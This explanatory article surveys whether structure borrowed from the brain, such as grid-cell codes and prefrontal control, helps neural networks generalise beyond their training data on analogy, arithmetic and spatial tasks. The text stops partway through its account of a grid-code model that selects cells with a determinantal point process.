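# Can structure borrowed from the brain make neural networks generalise beyond their training data? The evidence on analogy, arithmetic and spatial tasks

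## What generalising beyond the training data means, and what a network's design has to do with it

An artificial neural network is a program that learns a task from examples. It consists of layers of simple units joined by numerical weights, and training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match the correct answers in a set of training data. Researchers then test the network on new examples. The test is in-distribution if these come from the same source as the training data, as when a network that learned to add pairs of numbers below 100 is given other pairs below 100. The test is out-of-distribution (OOD) if the examples come from a different range or are of a different kind, and OOD generalisation means answering them correctly. People do this routinely, as when a child who has learned to add small numbers uses the same procedure to add large ones. Neural networks often fail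 as soon as the inputs leave the familiar range.

One proposed remedy comes from neuroscience. Animals can find their way through places they have never visited, and the brain circuits that support this have a distinctive organisation. Several research groups have built parts of that organisation into neural networks and tested these networks on analogies, arithmetic, long sequences and navigation.

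### Kinds of shift

The label "OOD" means only that training and test conditions differ. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which deals with systems that learn by trial and reward, points out that the label doesn't specify what changed. It could be the starting situation, what the learner observes, how the world responds, the reward, or several of these together. Work on brain-derived networks needs a similar classification, because five rather different changes are all called OOD.

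The simplest form of generalising beyond the training data is handling larger values. Mondal, Frankland and colleagues, in *Determinantal point process attention over grid cell code*, trained networks on problems whose numbers came from one small range and tested them on ranges progressively further away. Another form is handling longer inputs. A network that learned to add five-digit numbers may be given twenty-digit ones, in which every digit is familiar but the sum takes more steps. Both are called extrapolation, because the test values or lengths lie outside the range seen in training. The way a problem is written can turn one form into the other. The number 1,000,003 is a very unfamiliar magnitude if it enters the network as a single quantity, but an ordinary string of seven digits if it enters digit by digit.

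New items can also turn up in familiar roles. The parent of a parent is a grandparent in any family. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) explains that a system storing one fitted list of numbers for each person in its training data can connect Alice to her grandchild Charlie, but it has no list for David, Eve and Frank, who were not in the data. It lacks binding, a way of linking an item to a role so that the same rule applies to any item. In other cases the map is new. *A parietal grid-like code rotates with cognitive maps* gives the example of an unfamiliar grocery store, where a shopper expects the vegetables to be near the fruit although the floor plan is new. Finally, the appearance of the inputs may change while the right answers stay the same, as when a network trained to recognise objects in photographs is given sketches.

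### Why data never fix a rule

Good results in one range do not guarantee good results in another. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, states that low training error implies low error after deployment only if some relation holds between the two settings, and that this relation has to be assumed.

A small example shows why. Suppose an unknown function maps whole numbers from 0 to 18 to whole numbers from 0 to 18, and we have observed that 4 goes to 4, 8 goes to 8 and 11 goes to 11. Most people would guess that 0 goes to 0, because the rule "the output equals the input" fits so neatly. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give another rule, which adds the product (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) to x, counting in a circle so that 0 follows 18. The product is zero at 4, 8 and 11, so this rule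 also fits the observations, but it sends 0 to 9. In all, 19¹⁶ functions, about 288 quintillion, fit the three observations, and equal numbers of them give each of the nineteen possible answers for 0.

The usual ways of choosing between rules that fit the data do not remove the difficulty. Restricting the search to a small family of rules, such as the 361 straight lines available on this clock face, does not settle the choice, because an equally small family of cubics contains the rival. Favouring low powers of x fails when the true rule is something as simple as rounding down to the nearest ten. More generally, the no-free-lunch theorems show that a learner that beats chance on some problems must do worse than chance on others.

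A learner can generalise beyond its training data because of its inductive bias, which is anything in its design that makes it prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. The standard definition comes from the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who in 1980 described bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from agreement with the examples (quoted in a survey by Gordon and Desjardins). The bias may lie in the network's wiring, the format of its inputs or the training procedure.

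A learner cannot avoid needing an initial bias by learning one from earlier problems, because learning which rules to expect is itself a learning problem. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with a toy version of evolution. Every creature in an infinite population computes one fixed function from birth. Each day brings a number, and only the creatures whose function returns it unchanged survive. After days with 4, 8 and 11, all the survivors return these three numbers correctly. But if the first generation contained every possible function in equal shares, the survivors still do no better than chance on day four. Real chemistry did not start from equal shares, because simple circuits are easier to assemble than complicated ones, and selection could build on that bias. An animal's way of generalising is therefore also an inductive bias, with a very long history.

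### Convolution, the familiar example

The best-known bias in a network's wiring is convolution, long the standard design for image recognition. In a fully connected layer, each unit has a separate weight for every pixel. For an image of 100 by 100 pixels and a layer with as many units, that makes 100 million weights, and the network has to learn to detect edges in the top left corner separately from edges in the bottom right. A convolutional layer slides one small filter, perhaps 3 by 3 pixels with nine weights, across the whole image. Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues (2018), in *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks*, identify two assumptions in this design, that nearby pixels affect one another more than distant ones do and that the same rule is useful everywhere in the image. Both assumptions suit photographs but would be wrong for a table whose columns are in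 arbitrary order, and Battaglia and colleagues warn that a mismatched bias can make a network worse by constraining it too much.

Convolution is a hard constraint, since the network cannot represent anything that breaks it. A soft bias allows every solution but favours some. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues for soft biases, using the example of a polynomial with many terms and a penalty on each term that rises with the power of x. Such a model fits a straight line if the points lie on one, and curves only as much as the data require. In one set of experiments that Wilson cites, networks with a soft bias towards a symmetry often did as well as networks that enforced it, and did much better when the symmetry in the data was only approximate. Transformers, which relate all parts of an input to one another through learned attention weights, can respond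 more consistently to a shifted picture after training on images than convolutional networks do, because convolutional networks make errors in how they sample the image. Any case for building a regularity into a network therefore has to take into account that training can produce one without it.

### Straight lines beyond the data

A network with no special wiring has a bias too. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) worked out this bias for plain feedforward networks of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU outputs zero for any negative input and passes a positive input on unchanged, so its graph is two straight pieces that meet at a corner. A network of ReLUs computes a function made of many straight pieces. Inside the training range, fitting the data moves the corners so that short pieces follow a curve closely. Outside it, there are no data to place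 another corner, so the last piece continues in a straight line.

Take a network fitted to x² on the range from 0 to 10, whose last piece runs from the point (9, 81) to the point (10, 100). The slope of that piece is 19. At x = 20 the output is

100 + 19 × (20 − 10) = 290,

where the right answer is 400. At x = 100 it is 1,810, against a right answer of 10,000. More data between 0 and 10 would barely help. They would shorten the last piece and bring its slope closer to 20, the slope of the curve itself at x = 10, which lifts the output at x = 20 from 290 towards 300 and no further.

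A ReLU network's output has finitely many corners along any straight path, so it must eventually become a straight line. Xu and colleagues studied networks trained by gradient descent, the standard method of reducing the error in small steps. They proved that the slope of a two-layer ReLU network along any direction from the origin approaches a constant, and that the remaining deviation shrinks in inverse proportion to the distance. The proof assumes infinite width and infinitely small training steps. In experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, straight lines accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the outputs beyond the training range, and the outputs straightened almost immediately outside that range.

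Other kinds of unit fail differently. Rocha and colleagues trained three small networks to fit x² between −3 and 3. Outside that range, the ReLU network's output continued in straight lines. The output of a network of sigmoid units, which level off at both ends, flattened out near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. The third network used GELU units, a smoothed version of the ReLU that is common in transformers. At x = 200 it gave about 1,100, while the correct value is 40,000.

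All of this concerns curved targets. When the true function consists of straight pieces, a ReLU network can get it right at any distance from the training data. A network trained on a range that includes zero reproduces |x| with almost no error far outside that range. But the training data must contain every corner. Rocha and colleagues give the example of a sawtooth with fifty teeth, which a ReLU network can represent exactly but will still get wrong if the training data include only three. For linear targets with several inputs, Xu and colleagues also require the training data to extend in all directions from the origin.

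Xu and colleagues also applied this to finding the shortest route through a road network. One method repeatedly takes each junction, adds each neighbour's distance so far to the length of the connecting road, and keeps the smallest total. The adding is linear, but choosing the smallest total is not. They built that choice into a graph neural network, which passes information along the links between items, so the network had to learn only the adding. It extrapolated well to road networks and road lengths unlike those in training. A version that summed over the neighbours did not, although the two performed much more similarly within the training range. Critics of built-in structure say that such networks succeed because their design already contains the answer.

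Some networks drift towards a constant output far from their training data instead of extending in a straight line. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, tested networks that take images or text as input, across eight datasets, on inputs increasingly far from the training data. The outputs drifted towards a constant close to the single answer that would give the lowest average training error if the network ignored its input. Unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals in the later layers, so the network's fixed terms came to dominate the output. Exceptions included images deliberately altered to cause errors. Rocha and colleagues explain the two results by the setting in which each occurs. They find straight lines that grow without limit in networks with few inputs, unbounded numerical outputs and no internal rescaling of signals, and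 drift to a constant in large classifiers. The network does not continue the rule in either setting.

### The brain systems that designers have borrowed

The hippocampus and the neighbouring entorhinal cortex, deep in the temporal lobe, both matter for memory and navigation. In 1971 John O'Keefe found place cells in the rat hippocampus, which fired whenever the animal was at a particular spot in a room. Different cells fired at different spots. In 2005 May-Britt and Edvard Moser described grid cells in the entorhinal cortex, each of which fires at many places that form a repeating triangular pattern over the whole floor. The Nobel Assembly (2014), which awarded the three the prize in medicine, described the two cell types as parts of one circuit for positioning.

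According to *A principle of economy predicts the functional architecture of grid cells*, place cells reorganise dramatically in a new environment, while grid cells are thought to supply a fairly rigid set of coordinates. Grid cells are found in the entorhinal cortex, the hippocampus's main source of input. They come in modules, and the cells in a module share the same spacing and orientation but differ in where their pattern sits on the floor. *Network mechanisms of grid cells* gives spacings from 20 or 30 centimetres to several metres. The spacing grows from one module to the next by a factor that averages between 1.4 and 1.7, according to *A geometric attractor mechanism for self-organization of entorhinal grid modules*.

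The result is a periodic code, which represents a quantity by its position within several repeating cycles. In a simplified case, an animal moves along a corridor and its position is coded by two modules, with spacings of 30 and 50 centimetres. At 130 centimetres, it is 10 centimetres into a cycle of the first module and 30 into a cycle of the second. Both readings are needed to identify its position, and the combination is unique over 150 centimetres. A step of 20 centimetres advances both readings by 20 wherever the animal starts, with each reading returning to zero at the end of its cycle. The code for a movement is therefore the same in familiar and unfamiliar stretches of corridor, a property that interests people who build networks.

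Grid cells can keep track of an animal's position in complete darkness because they draw on its sense of its own movement, according to *The Contribution of Spatially Tuned Brain Cells to Human Navigation Performance*. Keeping track of position by adding up one's own movements is called path integration, and its errors accumulate. In *Grid cells accurately track movement during path integration-based navigation*, Peng, Throm and colleagues (2025) had 17 mice search an arena for a lever and return home in the dark, and the mice missed by more after longer searches. The cells' stable triangular firing pattern, which was clear when the same mice foraged at random, disappeared during the task. The correlation between a cell's firing maps was about 0.81 between two foraging sessions, but only about 0.01 between foraging and the task in darkness. Cells that tended to fire together still did so,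 and on the way home the pattern re-anchored to the lever. The single fixed grid shown in textbooks, which engineers usually copy, therefore describes random foraging better than navigation towards a goal.

The code may also represent things other than space. Mondal and colleagues list reports of grid-like activity for tones and odours. *Non-hexagonal neural dynamics in vowel space* describes a 2016 experiment in which people in a brain scanner watched a cartoon-like bird's neck and legs change length. The two lengths define a two-dimensional space, and the signal had the six-fold symmetry that a triangular grid would produce. Ma and Kragel (2026), in *Emotion knowledge is structured in a grid-like coordinate system*, found the same symmetry in the prefrontal cortex for emotions arranged by pleasantness and intensity. This is indirect evidence of grid cells, because scanners measure blood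 flow over many thousands of cells. The evidence is also mixed, since the vowel study itself did not find the hexagonal pattern for speech sounds.

The other borrowed idea comes from the prefrontal cortex, the region behind the forehead. *The role of prefrontal cortex in cognitive control and executive function* summarises Earl Miller and Jonathan Cohen's 2001 proposal that this region maintains a pattern of activity that represents the current goal and biases processing elsewhere in the brain. For example, someone naming the ink colour of the word "red" printed in green needs this signal to suppress the habit of reading the word. Designers have adapted this into a separate controller that holds the rule while other parts of the network handle the particulars.

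### Six questions for every case

Systems that borrow from these circuits differ in almost every respect, and the same six questions make them comparable.

1. What did the designers borrow? A firing pattern that physiologists have measured is a more definite loan than a general idea about control, and an anatomical name can cover a component that resembles the anatomy only loosely.
2. Did they build the part by hand, or did the network learn it? Hand-built structure is whatever the designers fixed before training. If it helps, it is useful once present, and whether training would ever have produced it remains open.
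3. Which shift did they test? Success with larger values implies little about new items or new maps.
4. Which baselines did they use? A baseline is a comparison model trained and tested on the same data, and a win over a poorly chosen one proves little.
5. What do the ablations show? An ablation removes or replaces one part of a system and leaves the rest alone. Designers who add a brain-derived part usually change other things at the same time, such as the training objective or the form of the inputs, and any of these might account for the gain.
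6. Who has repeated the result? Outside groups choose their own settings and their own harder tests, and a gain that depended on the original choices can vanish in their hands.

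## Why borrow structure from the brain, and why it might not help

People and animals can handle changes that make many trained networks fail, often after seeing only a few examples of the new situation. Many rules fit any set of examples, so this success must come from good inductive biases. To build a network that generalises as well, a designer has to find a suitable bias among an enormous number of possible ones. The brain is a reasonable place to start looking because it has at least one set of biases that works, and physiologists can observe part of it, for instance in the firing of grid cells.

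Sinz, Pitkow and colleagues (2019) argue in *Engineering a Less Artificial Intelligence* that artificial networks often learn patterns that hold only in the training data because their biases are rather unspecific. They suggest that neuroscience could make these biases more specific by providing constraints on a network's wiring and on how it represents its inputs.

*Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (Goyal and Bengio, 2022) draws more on deliberate human thought than on brain circuits. Goyal and Bengio suggest that a few general principles could explain much of intelligence, and that designers could build these into networks. One is that knowledge comes in separate pieces that people can recombine. Another is that a change in the world usually has a local cause. For example, putting on sunglasses changes every point in the visual image, even though only one fact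 about the world has changed. A learner that represents the scene by its causes has to update only one item, while a learner that works from the raw image receives a completely new input.

*Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (Zador, Richards and colleagues, 2022) makes the most ambitious version of the case for borrowing from the brain. Its 27 authors, including the deep-learning pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, argue that neuroscience has long driven progress in AI and that faster progress requires investment in basic research joining the two fields, which they call NeuroAI. Their proposed goal is an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial animal would have to deal with the physical world as skilfully as a real one.

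A rat in an unfamiliar maze already has inherited wiring and a lifetime of moving around, whereas a network in a typical experiment starts from random weights. Comparing how many examples each needs therefore exaggerates how much the rat learns from the maze itself. Proponents can accept this, since inherited wiring is what they want to copy. But it is unclear how much of the rat's advantage comes from wiring and how much from experience. If it is mostly experience, more varied training data would help more than a new design.

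### What AI has already taken from neuroscience

Zador and colleagues' historical claim matters because a source of useful ideas in the past may provide more. The early history supports their claim. John von Neumann's 1945 report on the design of an electronic computer, the EDVAC, cited only one work, the 1943 paper in which Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts treated nervous activity as a form of logic. According to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, von Neumann also devoted a chapter to whether the machine was sufficiently brain-like.

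Artificial networks store what they learn in the strength of their connections, which is also an idea from neuroscience. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* lists several other borrowed ideas, including convolution, which goes back to work on the visual cortex, and dropout, which switches off random units during training and resembles the failure of synapses to transmit a signal.

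According to the same essay, the transformer, introduced in 2017, moved away from brain-like design. Until then, recurrent networks, which carry an internal state from one step to the next as brain circuits do, had seemed the best way to handle speech and language. They were hard to train on long sequences because the error signal shrank or grew out of control as it passed back through the steps. A transformer avoids this by taking in all the words together, each tagged with its position. Its attention operation also multiplies one set of activities by another, which would be awkward for neurons.

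In October 2026 Renato Duarte, a researcher at the University of Coimbra, analysed citations to try to measure what neuroscience and AI take from each other. In The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026), Duarte describes a connection that is real and growing but narrow. Neuroscience mostly takes tools from AI, while much of what AI takes from neuroscience is classical concepts. Duarte adds that the mechanisms behind AI's recent achievements owe surprisingly little to neuroscience.

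Two commentaries in The Transmitter's *NeuroAI* section gave neuroscience more credit. One argues that citation graphs may underestimate its influence, because ideas also travel with people who move between the fields. This is plausible, since an engineer with a background in neuroscience doesn't cite a textbook for every idea, but it is hard to measure. The other points to the rising number of neuro-inspired AI papers and to design choices in current AI tools that parallel supposed properties of the brain. This evidence is weaker, because the number of such papers can rise while their share of a fast-growing field falls, and an engineer can arrive at the same solution as evolution without borrowing it.

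David Sussillo, a computational neuroscientist who has worked at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs, was one of the 27 authors of the 2022 paper. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience gave AI its start* (2026), an interview with Sussillo, describes the two fields as having diverged, with AI likely to help neuroscience in the short term and neuroscience perhaps still able to help AI in the long term. A speaker at a National Academies workshop in the United States was blunter, imagining AI thanking neuroscience and then asking, "But what have you done for me lately?" The speaker had taken part in MICrONS, a large project to map a piece of mouse visual cortex, and wondered why it had not had a bigger impact on AI. The speaker noted that ideas from neuroscience are cheap to try out in software, so the puzzle is why the expensive experiments have not contributed more.

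All of this is only loosely related to generalisation beyond the training data. Dropout, for example, became popular because it reduces errors on new examples that resemble the training data.

### Computation against built-in knowledge

The transformer's rise fits a pattern that Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), called "the bitter lesson" in a 2019 essay. AI researchers repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into their systems. This helped at first, but progress then stalled, and general methods that could use more computation overtook those systems. Sutton's examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

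The Transmitter's *Accepting “the bitter lesson” and embracing the brain’s complexity* urges neuroscientists to apply the lesson to their own data. It quotes Sutton's view that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about them, such as simple ideas about space, objects and symmetries. Designers hope to get these same ideas from grid cells and the hippocampus, so Sutton's view directly conflicts with the brain-derived programme.

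Scale can also reduce the need to generalise beyond the training data, because a data set covering a large part of the internet includes examples of many kinds of numbers, maps and puzzles. Large general-purpose models with no brain-derived parts now do many of the tasks used to test brain-derived networks.

More data from the same range helps much less. Rocha and colleagues fitted x² between −3 and 3 with ReLU networks that could have at most twelve corners, and raised the number of training points from 5 to 150. The error inside the range fell from 0.399 to 0.052, but the number of corners in use rose only from 10 to 12. The extra points improved the placement of the corners, but the output beyond the last corner was still a straight line.

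Larger networks reduce the error inside the training range further, but the size needed rises steeply with the number of inputs. To keep the error on a smooth curved target below ε with d inputs, a ReLU network needs on the order of ε^(−d/2) straight pieces. For an error of 0.01, that is about 100 pieces with two inputs and about 10 billion with ten. Rocha and colleagues also cite a study of 20,910 networks by Delétang and colleagues, in which the type of architecture predicted whether a network would generalise beyond its training data. Extra data and training time did not help networks with unsuitable architectures.

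General methods also contain some built-in structure. Sutton accepts that modern vision networks still use convolution, which takes little compute and makes few assumptions about what is in the picture. Researchers might likewise keep a brain-derived part if it were equally general. Its advantage would have to last as the network and its baselines grow, which a comparison between small networks cannot show.

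### A bias has to fit the task

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert published in the 1990s, apply to brains as well as programs, so a brain does better than chance only on tasks whose regularities match its biases.

The world in which animals evolved does have such regularities. A step of one metre north has the same effect wherever it starts, and a periodic code builds this in. The same code suits addition, because adding 5 is the same step from 10 as from 110, but it does not suit doubling, which adds 10 to 10 but 110 to 110. A designer who uses a spatial code for numbers is assuming that the new task shares this regularity.

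An experiment by Rocha and colleagues tested a bias that fits only part of a task. Networks had to learn the function 1/r², where r is a point's distance from the centre, so direction made no difference. One group had this symmetry built in, receiving only the distance as input. Their error was 0.049 on familiar inputs and 0.046 in unfamiliar directions, but at unfamiliar distances it was 4.88, about twice the 2.42 of ordinary networks.

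Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, reach a similar view of a different family of systems, which combine neural networks with explicit logical rules. They report successes beyond the training data, such as systems that learn addition on short numbers and then add longer ones, or that learn the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with a few disks and then solve it with more. But they warn that incorrect or overly restrictive constraints can make a system worse, and they call for tests of how the gains depend on whether the built-in knowledge still holds in the new setting.

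The no-free-lunch theorems give no reason to expect brain-derived biases to fail, because they average over all conceivable tasks, most of which have no pattern and don't need solving. But they do mean that a good result on spatial navigation is little evidence that the same bias will help with analogies or arithmetic, which need their own tests.

### Exactness, and who supplies it

Rocha and colleagues set a stricter condition for extrapolation, which they call exactness at inference (when a trained system is used). They argue that a system generalises beyond its training data on a given input only if the representation it uses there is structurally equivalent to the process that produced the data. The representation's parts and operations must correspond to those of the process in a way that preserves the relations between them for every permitted input. A calculator that computes x² by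 multiplying x by itself meets this condition, but a network that approximates x² with many short straight lines does not, however small its error on the training data. When Rocha and colleagues trained a network of twelve units to trace a circle of radius 1, it drew a polygon with twelve corners, whose radius was off by up to 0.08. More corners would have reduced the error but never removed it.

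A program that adds up given probabilities by the correct formula is exact in this sense, even though its answers are fractions. A network that rounds its output to yes or no is not, because it still uses a fitted boundary. An exact system can find its rule by any method, including training. One system that Rocha and colleagues discuss searched for a logical rule by gradually adjusting weights, then extracted the rule and discarded the network. It had trained on the integers from 0 to 6, and the extracted program worked on integers of any size.

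Most networks mix exact and fitted parts. Rocha and colleagues argue that in these networks a computed quantity is subject to the limits of every fitted part on its inference path, the chain of computation that produces it. Fitted parts elsewhere in the network do not affect it. This explains the experiment with distance and direction. The network discarded the direction before reaching any fitted part, so new directions did no harm, but the distance passed through a fitted part. A Hamiltonian neural network, which simulates physical motion, is another example. Its designers build in the equations that turn energy into motion, and the network learns only how energy depends on the state of the system. The simulated motion therefore conserves energy exactly, but its path is only approximately right.

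Errors from fitted parts also grow when a network uses one stage after another. Suppose each stage adds an error of 0.0001 and can at most double any error it receives. After twenty stages the error can reach

0.0001 × (2²⁰ − 1) ≈ 105.

An exact stage contributes no error, so there is none to double. When stages are inexact, this doubling is one reason a network that does single steps very well can fail on long chains of reasoning.

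Suppose a designer feeds a hand-built periodic code into an ordinary trained network that gives the answer. The code is correct at any distance, but the answer will be correct only where the code turns distant inputs into ones the network was trained on.

Rocha and colleagues trained systems on the function sin(x² + y²), using points where u = x² + y² lay between 1 and 4.84, and tested them up to u = 16. The sine function repeats every 2π, or about 6.28, so its value at u = 8 is the same as at about 1.72, which is inside the training range. There is no such counterpart for u = 5.5. Overall, 56.3% of the distant test points had a counterpart in the training range. A program that searched through formulas found the correct one and answered these points almost perfectly. Networks built from sine units fitted the training data 6 to 100 times more closely than ReLU networks. Beyond the training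 data, however, their error was still between 1.10 and 1.31, compared with 2.33 for the ReLU networks, on a function whose values always lie between −1 and 1. Periodic units were not enough, because the networks had not learned the right way to combine them.

The formula search succeeded partly because people had put the sine function on its list of permitted operations. When Rocha and colleagues removed it, the search returned a wrong formula. The poor fit showed that something was wrong, but not which operation was missing. They find that every exact design they examine, from convolution-like symmetries to Hamiltonian networks, likewise depends on a person knowing the right structure and building it in. Such knowledge does not accumulate, since building rotation into a network does not teach it the law of gravity, and making the network larger enlarges only its fitted part. If this is right,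 a brain-derived network that extrapolates may be better evidence of what its designers knew than of how brains work.

Rocha and colleagues offer a partial answer. An ordinary network, which can fit even randomly assigned labels, also depends on biases that people choose through its architecture, training procedure and starting weights. Built-in structure is easier to inspect and dispute than those choices. Brain-derived structure has a further advantage in principle, because it evolved long before anyone wrote the test. In practice, the designer still decides which circuit to copy and how to present the task to it, and can adjust both until the results look good.

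The criterion is also demanding, because Rocha and colleagues would accept only exact agreement under a deliberately difficult shift as a counterexample. High accuracy on new inputs would not be enough, yet many users would be content with a network that is right 95% of the time where its rival is right 40%. A person does not always have to supply the exact part. Marra and colleagues note that developers now give large models theorem provers and other tools. When a model writes a program and a computer runs it, the choice of program is approximate but the execution is exact.

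### Which features of the brain to copy

Anyone who borrows structure from the brain has to choose a level of description. In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels, which are the problem, the procedure and the machinery. In path integration, the problem is to work out a position from one's own movements. One procedure uses several cyclic counters with different periods. The machinery in animals is a network of spiking cells with particular connections. A programmer can write the counters in a few lines, whereas a simulation of the cells is slow and requires many further choices, such as how noisy the cells should be. Advocates of borrowing from the brain differ on where the useful bias lies. Sinz and colleagues look to wiring and representations, while Goyal and Bengio look to the organisation of thought.

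Some features of brains may exist for reasons that do not apply to computers. Neurons are slow and noisy, and their connections need energy and space. A periodic code like that of grid cells may be a good way to track position with such components, but a digital computer can add each step to a stored number. Researchers dispute whether grid cells emerge in networks that learn to navigate, which would suggest that the task calls for them. It is also unclear which pattern to copy, because the stable grid seen in foraging mice disappeared when they searched for a goal in the dark.

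Copying a part of the brain also does not guarantee that the network will use it as the animal does. Marra and colleagues describe a driving system with a built-in rule to stop for red lights and pedestrians. The system can follow this rule even if its internal signal for "red light" also responds to pedestrians, because both lead to the same action. The mistake becomes dangerous in an emergency vehicle, which may cross red lights but must still stop for people. Similarly, a component named after the hippocampus may improve a network's score by doing something the hippocampus does not do.

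Critics often add that aeroplanes do not flap their wings. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why AI Is Doomed Without Neuroscience*, a newsletter article, answers that the Wright brothers did study how birds fly. It also quotes the reply that aeronautical engineers never aimed at "bird-level" flight, whereas AI researchers do aim at human-level intelligence. That reply is stronger for tasks where human performance is the standard than for adding hundred-digit numbers. A more practical answer is that researchers don't have to decide in advance how much biological detail to copy. Software experiments are easy to run, and an ablation can replace a brain-derived part with a simpler one that does the same job. If the simpler part works equally well, the biological detail was not needed.

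### How far people themselves extrapolate

People do not extrapolate well on some of these tasks, though the argument for copying the brain assumes that they do. In *Iterated Learning*, Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky (2007) asked people to learn from examples how one quantity depended on another, then used each person's answers to train the next. Within nine rounds, most of these chains of learners had settled on an increasing straight line, even when the first person had seen a curve, a decreasing line or random pairs. People evidently expect straight lines, and a ReLU network also continues in a straight line beyond its data. A network with the human bias would therefore extrapolate x² no better than a ReLU network does.

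Arithmetic without schooling also has limits. Pica, Lemer and colleagues (2004), in *Exact and Approximate Arithmetic in an Amazonian Indigene Group*, studied speakers of Mundurukú, a language with no words for numbers above five. The speakers could compare and add large quantities approximately, far beyond the numbers they could name, but failed at exact arithmetic with numbers larger than four or five. The brain's inherited sense of quantity therefore does not by itself provide a rule for exact addition.

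People who have been to school can add numbers of any length, given time and paper, because they have learned a procedure that applies the same few steps to every column of digits. For arithmetic, the ability worth copying may be the ability to hold a rule and apply it to any items. That is closer to binding, and to the prefrontal cortex's supposed role as a controller, than to a code for magnitude. The case for copying grid cells is stronger for tasks that animals do well, such as finding a way through a place they have never visited.

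## A grid-cell code with a selection rule, tested on analogies and arithmetic

Animals use grid cells to navigate. Mondal and colleagues, at Princeton University and the University of California, Los Angeles, tested whether the same code could help neural networks solve analogies and arithmetic problems. They described the firing of grid cells with a formula, used it to encode the inputs of the problems, and fed the result to ordinary networks. They trained the networks on numbers below 100 and tested them on numbers up to 999. With the grid code alone, the networks mostly failed. When a second component selected which grid cells the networks could use, they solved analogies and additions almost perfectly at every distance from the training range, and about two thirds of the multiplications.

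### The problems

In these tests, an analogy consists of four points in a plane, A, B, C and D, with whole-number coordinates, where the step from A to B is the same as the step from C to D. If A is (10, 20), B is (14, 23) and C is (50, 60), then D is (54, 63). The idea goes back to a 1973 model by the psychologists David Rumelhart and Adele Abrahamson, in which words occupy positions in a space of meanings, and "king", "queen", "man" and "woman" form the corners of a parallelogram. Mondal and colleagues give their networks the positions directly, without using words.

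The network is given A, B and C and picks D from seven options. The other six are random wrong locations, so a random guess is right about 14% of the time. In training, both coordinates run from 0 to 99. The networks learned from 80% of these problems, and the other 20% were used to check them within the same range.

There are two kinds of harder test, translation and scaling. Translation moves all four locations by the same multiple of 100 in both coordinates, which gives nine regions, from 100–199 to 900–999. Scaling multiplies every coordinate by the same whole number, up to 9, so larger multipliers spread the problems over a larger area and increase the steps between locations.

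In the arithmetic problems, the network receives two locations and a signal to add or multiply them coordinate by coordinate. For (3, 5) and (20, 7), the sum is (23, 12) and the product is (60, 35). The network again chooses from seven options. The test answers lie in the same nine ranges, from 100–199 up to 900–999.

### From a location to 900 numbers

Each simulated grid cell responds to a location A with an activity of

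max(0, cos z₀ + cos z₁ + cos z₂), where zᵢ = bᵢ · (F·A + offset).

The three b's are arrows of length 1 pointing at 0, 60 and 120 degrees, and the dot product measures how far a location lies in an arrow's direction. Each cosine produces a set of parallel stripes across the plane, and the three sets add up to peaks in a triangular pattern. Taking the maximum with zero removes negative values, since a cell cannot fire at a negative rate. F sets how closely the stripes are packed, and the offset shifts the whole pattern. A cell's activity ranges from 0 to 3.

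The lowest of the nine frequencies is 0.0028 × 2π, which makes a stripe repeat every 357 units. Each further frequency is √2 times the one before. Mondal and colleagues took this ratio from a calculation of which spacing covers a given space with the fewest cells. The best ratio lies between √2 (about 1.41) and √e (about 1.65), close to the ratios that physiologists measure between grid modules. Using nine frequencies is also realistic, as estimates for the entorhinal cortex run from 8 to 12. Each frequency has 100 offsets, so 900 cells cover a space of 1,000 by 1,000 locations.

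Eight steps of √2 make a factor of 16, so the stripes of the highest frequency repeat every 22.3 units. Take a cell of that frequency with an offset of zero. Its activity is 3 at (0, 0), zero at (30, 0), and 2.99 at (22, 13), where the next peak almost falls. (The article's web page has lost the root sign and gives the factor as 2. That would make the three shortest periods about 5.6, 2.8 and 1.4 units, and the pattern would repeat even more often than in the calculations below.)

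Mondal and colleagues took the formula for the code from an existing model of grid cells, so the networks do not learn it. They assumed that a brain or a network had already acquired such a code for the whole space, including the test regions.

### Choosing cells by their determinant

A network that receives all 900 cells can solve the training problems in a way that fails outside the training region. The low-frequency cells change slowly across the plane, so within the training square their activity roughly indicates location. The network can use this to reduce its training error, but in a distant region the activity of these cells takes values that did not occur in training.

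Mondal and colleagues therefore select cells with a rule adapted from determinantal point processes, or DPPs. These probability models were developed in physics to describe particles that repel one another, and machine-learning researchers use them to pick varied sets of items, for instance in recommender systems. A DPP gives each subset of items a probability proportional to the determinant of its covariance matrix, a table of how much each item varies and how much each pair varies together.

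For two cells with variances a and b and covariance c, the determinant is ab − c². If the cells are independent and each has a variance of 4, the determinant is 16. If their covariance rises to 3.9, so that one nearly duplicates the other, it falls to 0.79. If they are independent but one has a variance of only 0.1, it is 0.4. The determinant is therefore high when the cells vary a lot over the training data and do not duplicate one another.

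A hundred cells have 2¹⁰⁰ possible subsets, about 10³⁰, and nobody knows an efficient way to find the best one exactly. Mondal and colleagues replace the choice between on and off with a gate g for each cell, which a function σ squeezes into the range from 0 to 1. They then adjust the gates in small steps to increase

Σ log det[ diag(σ(g_f)) (V_f − I) + I ],

summed over the nine frequencies f. V_f is a 100-by-100 matrix that measures how the cells of one frequency vary together over the training square, diag(σ(g_f)) is a matrix with the gates on its diagonal, and I is the identity matrix.

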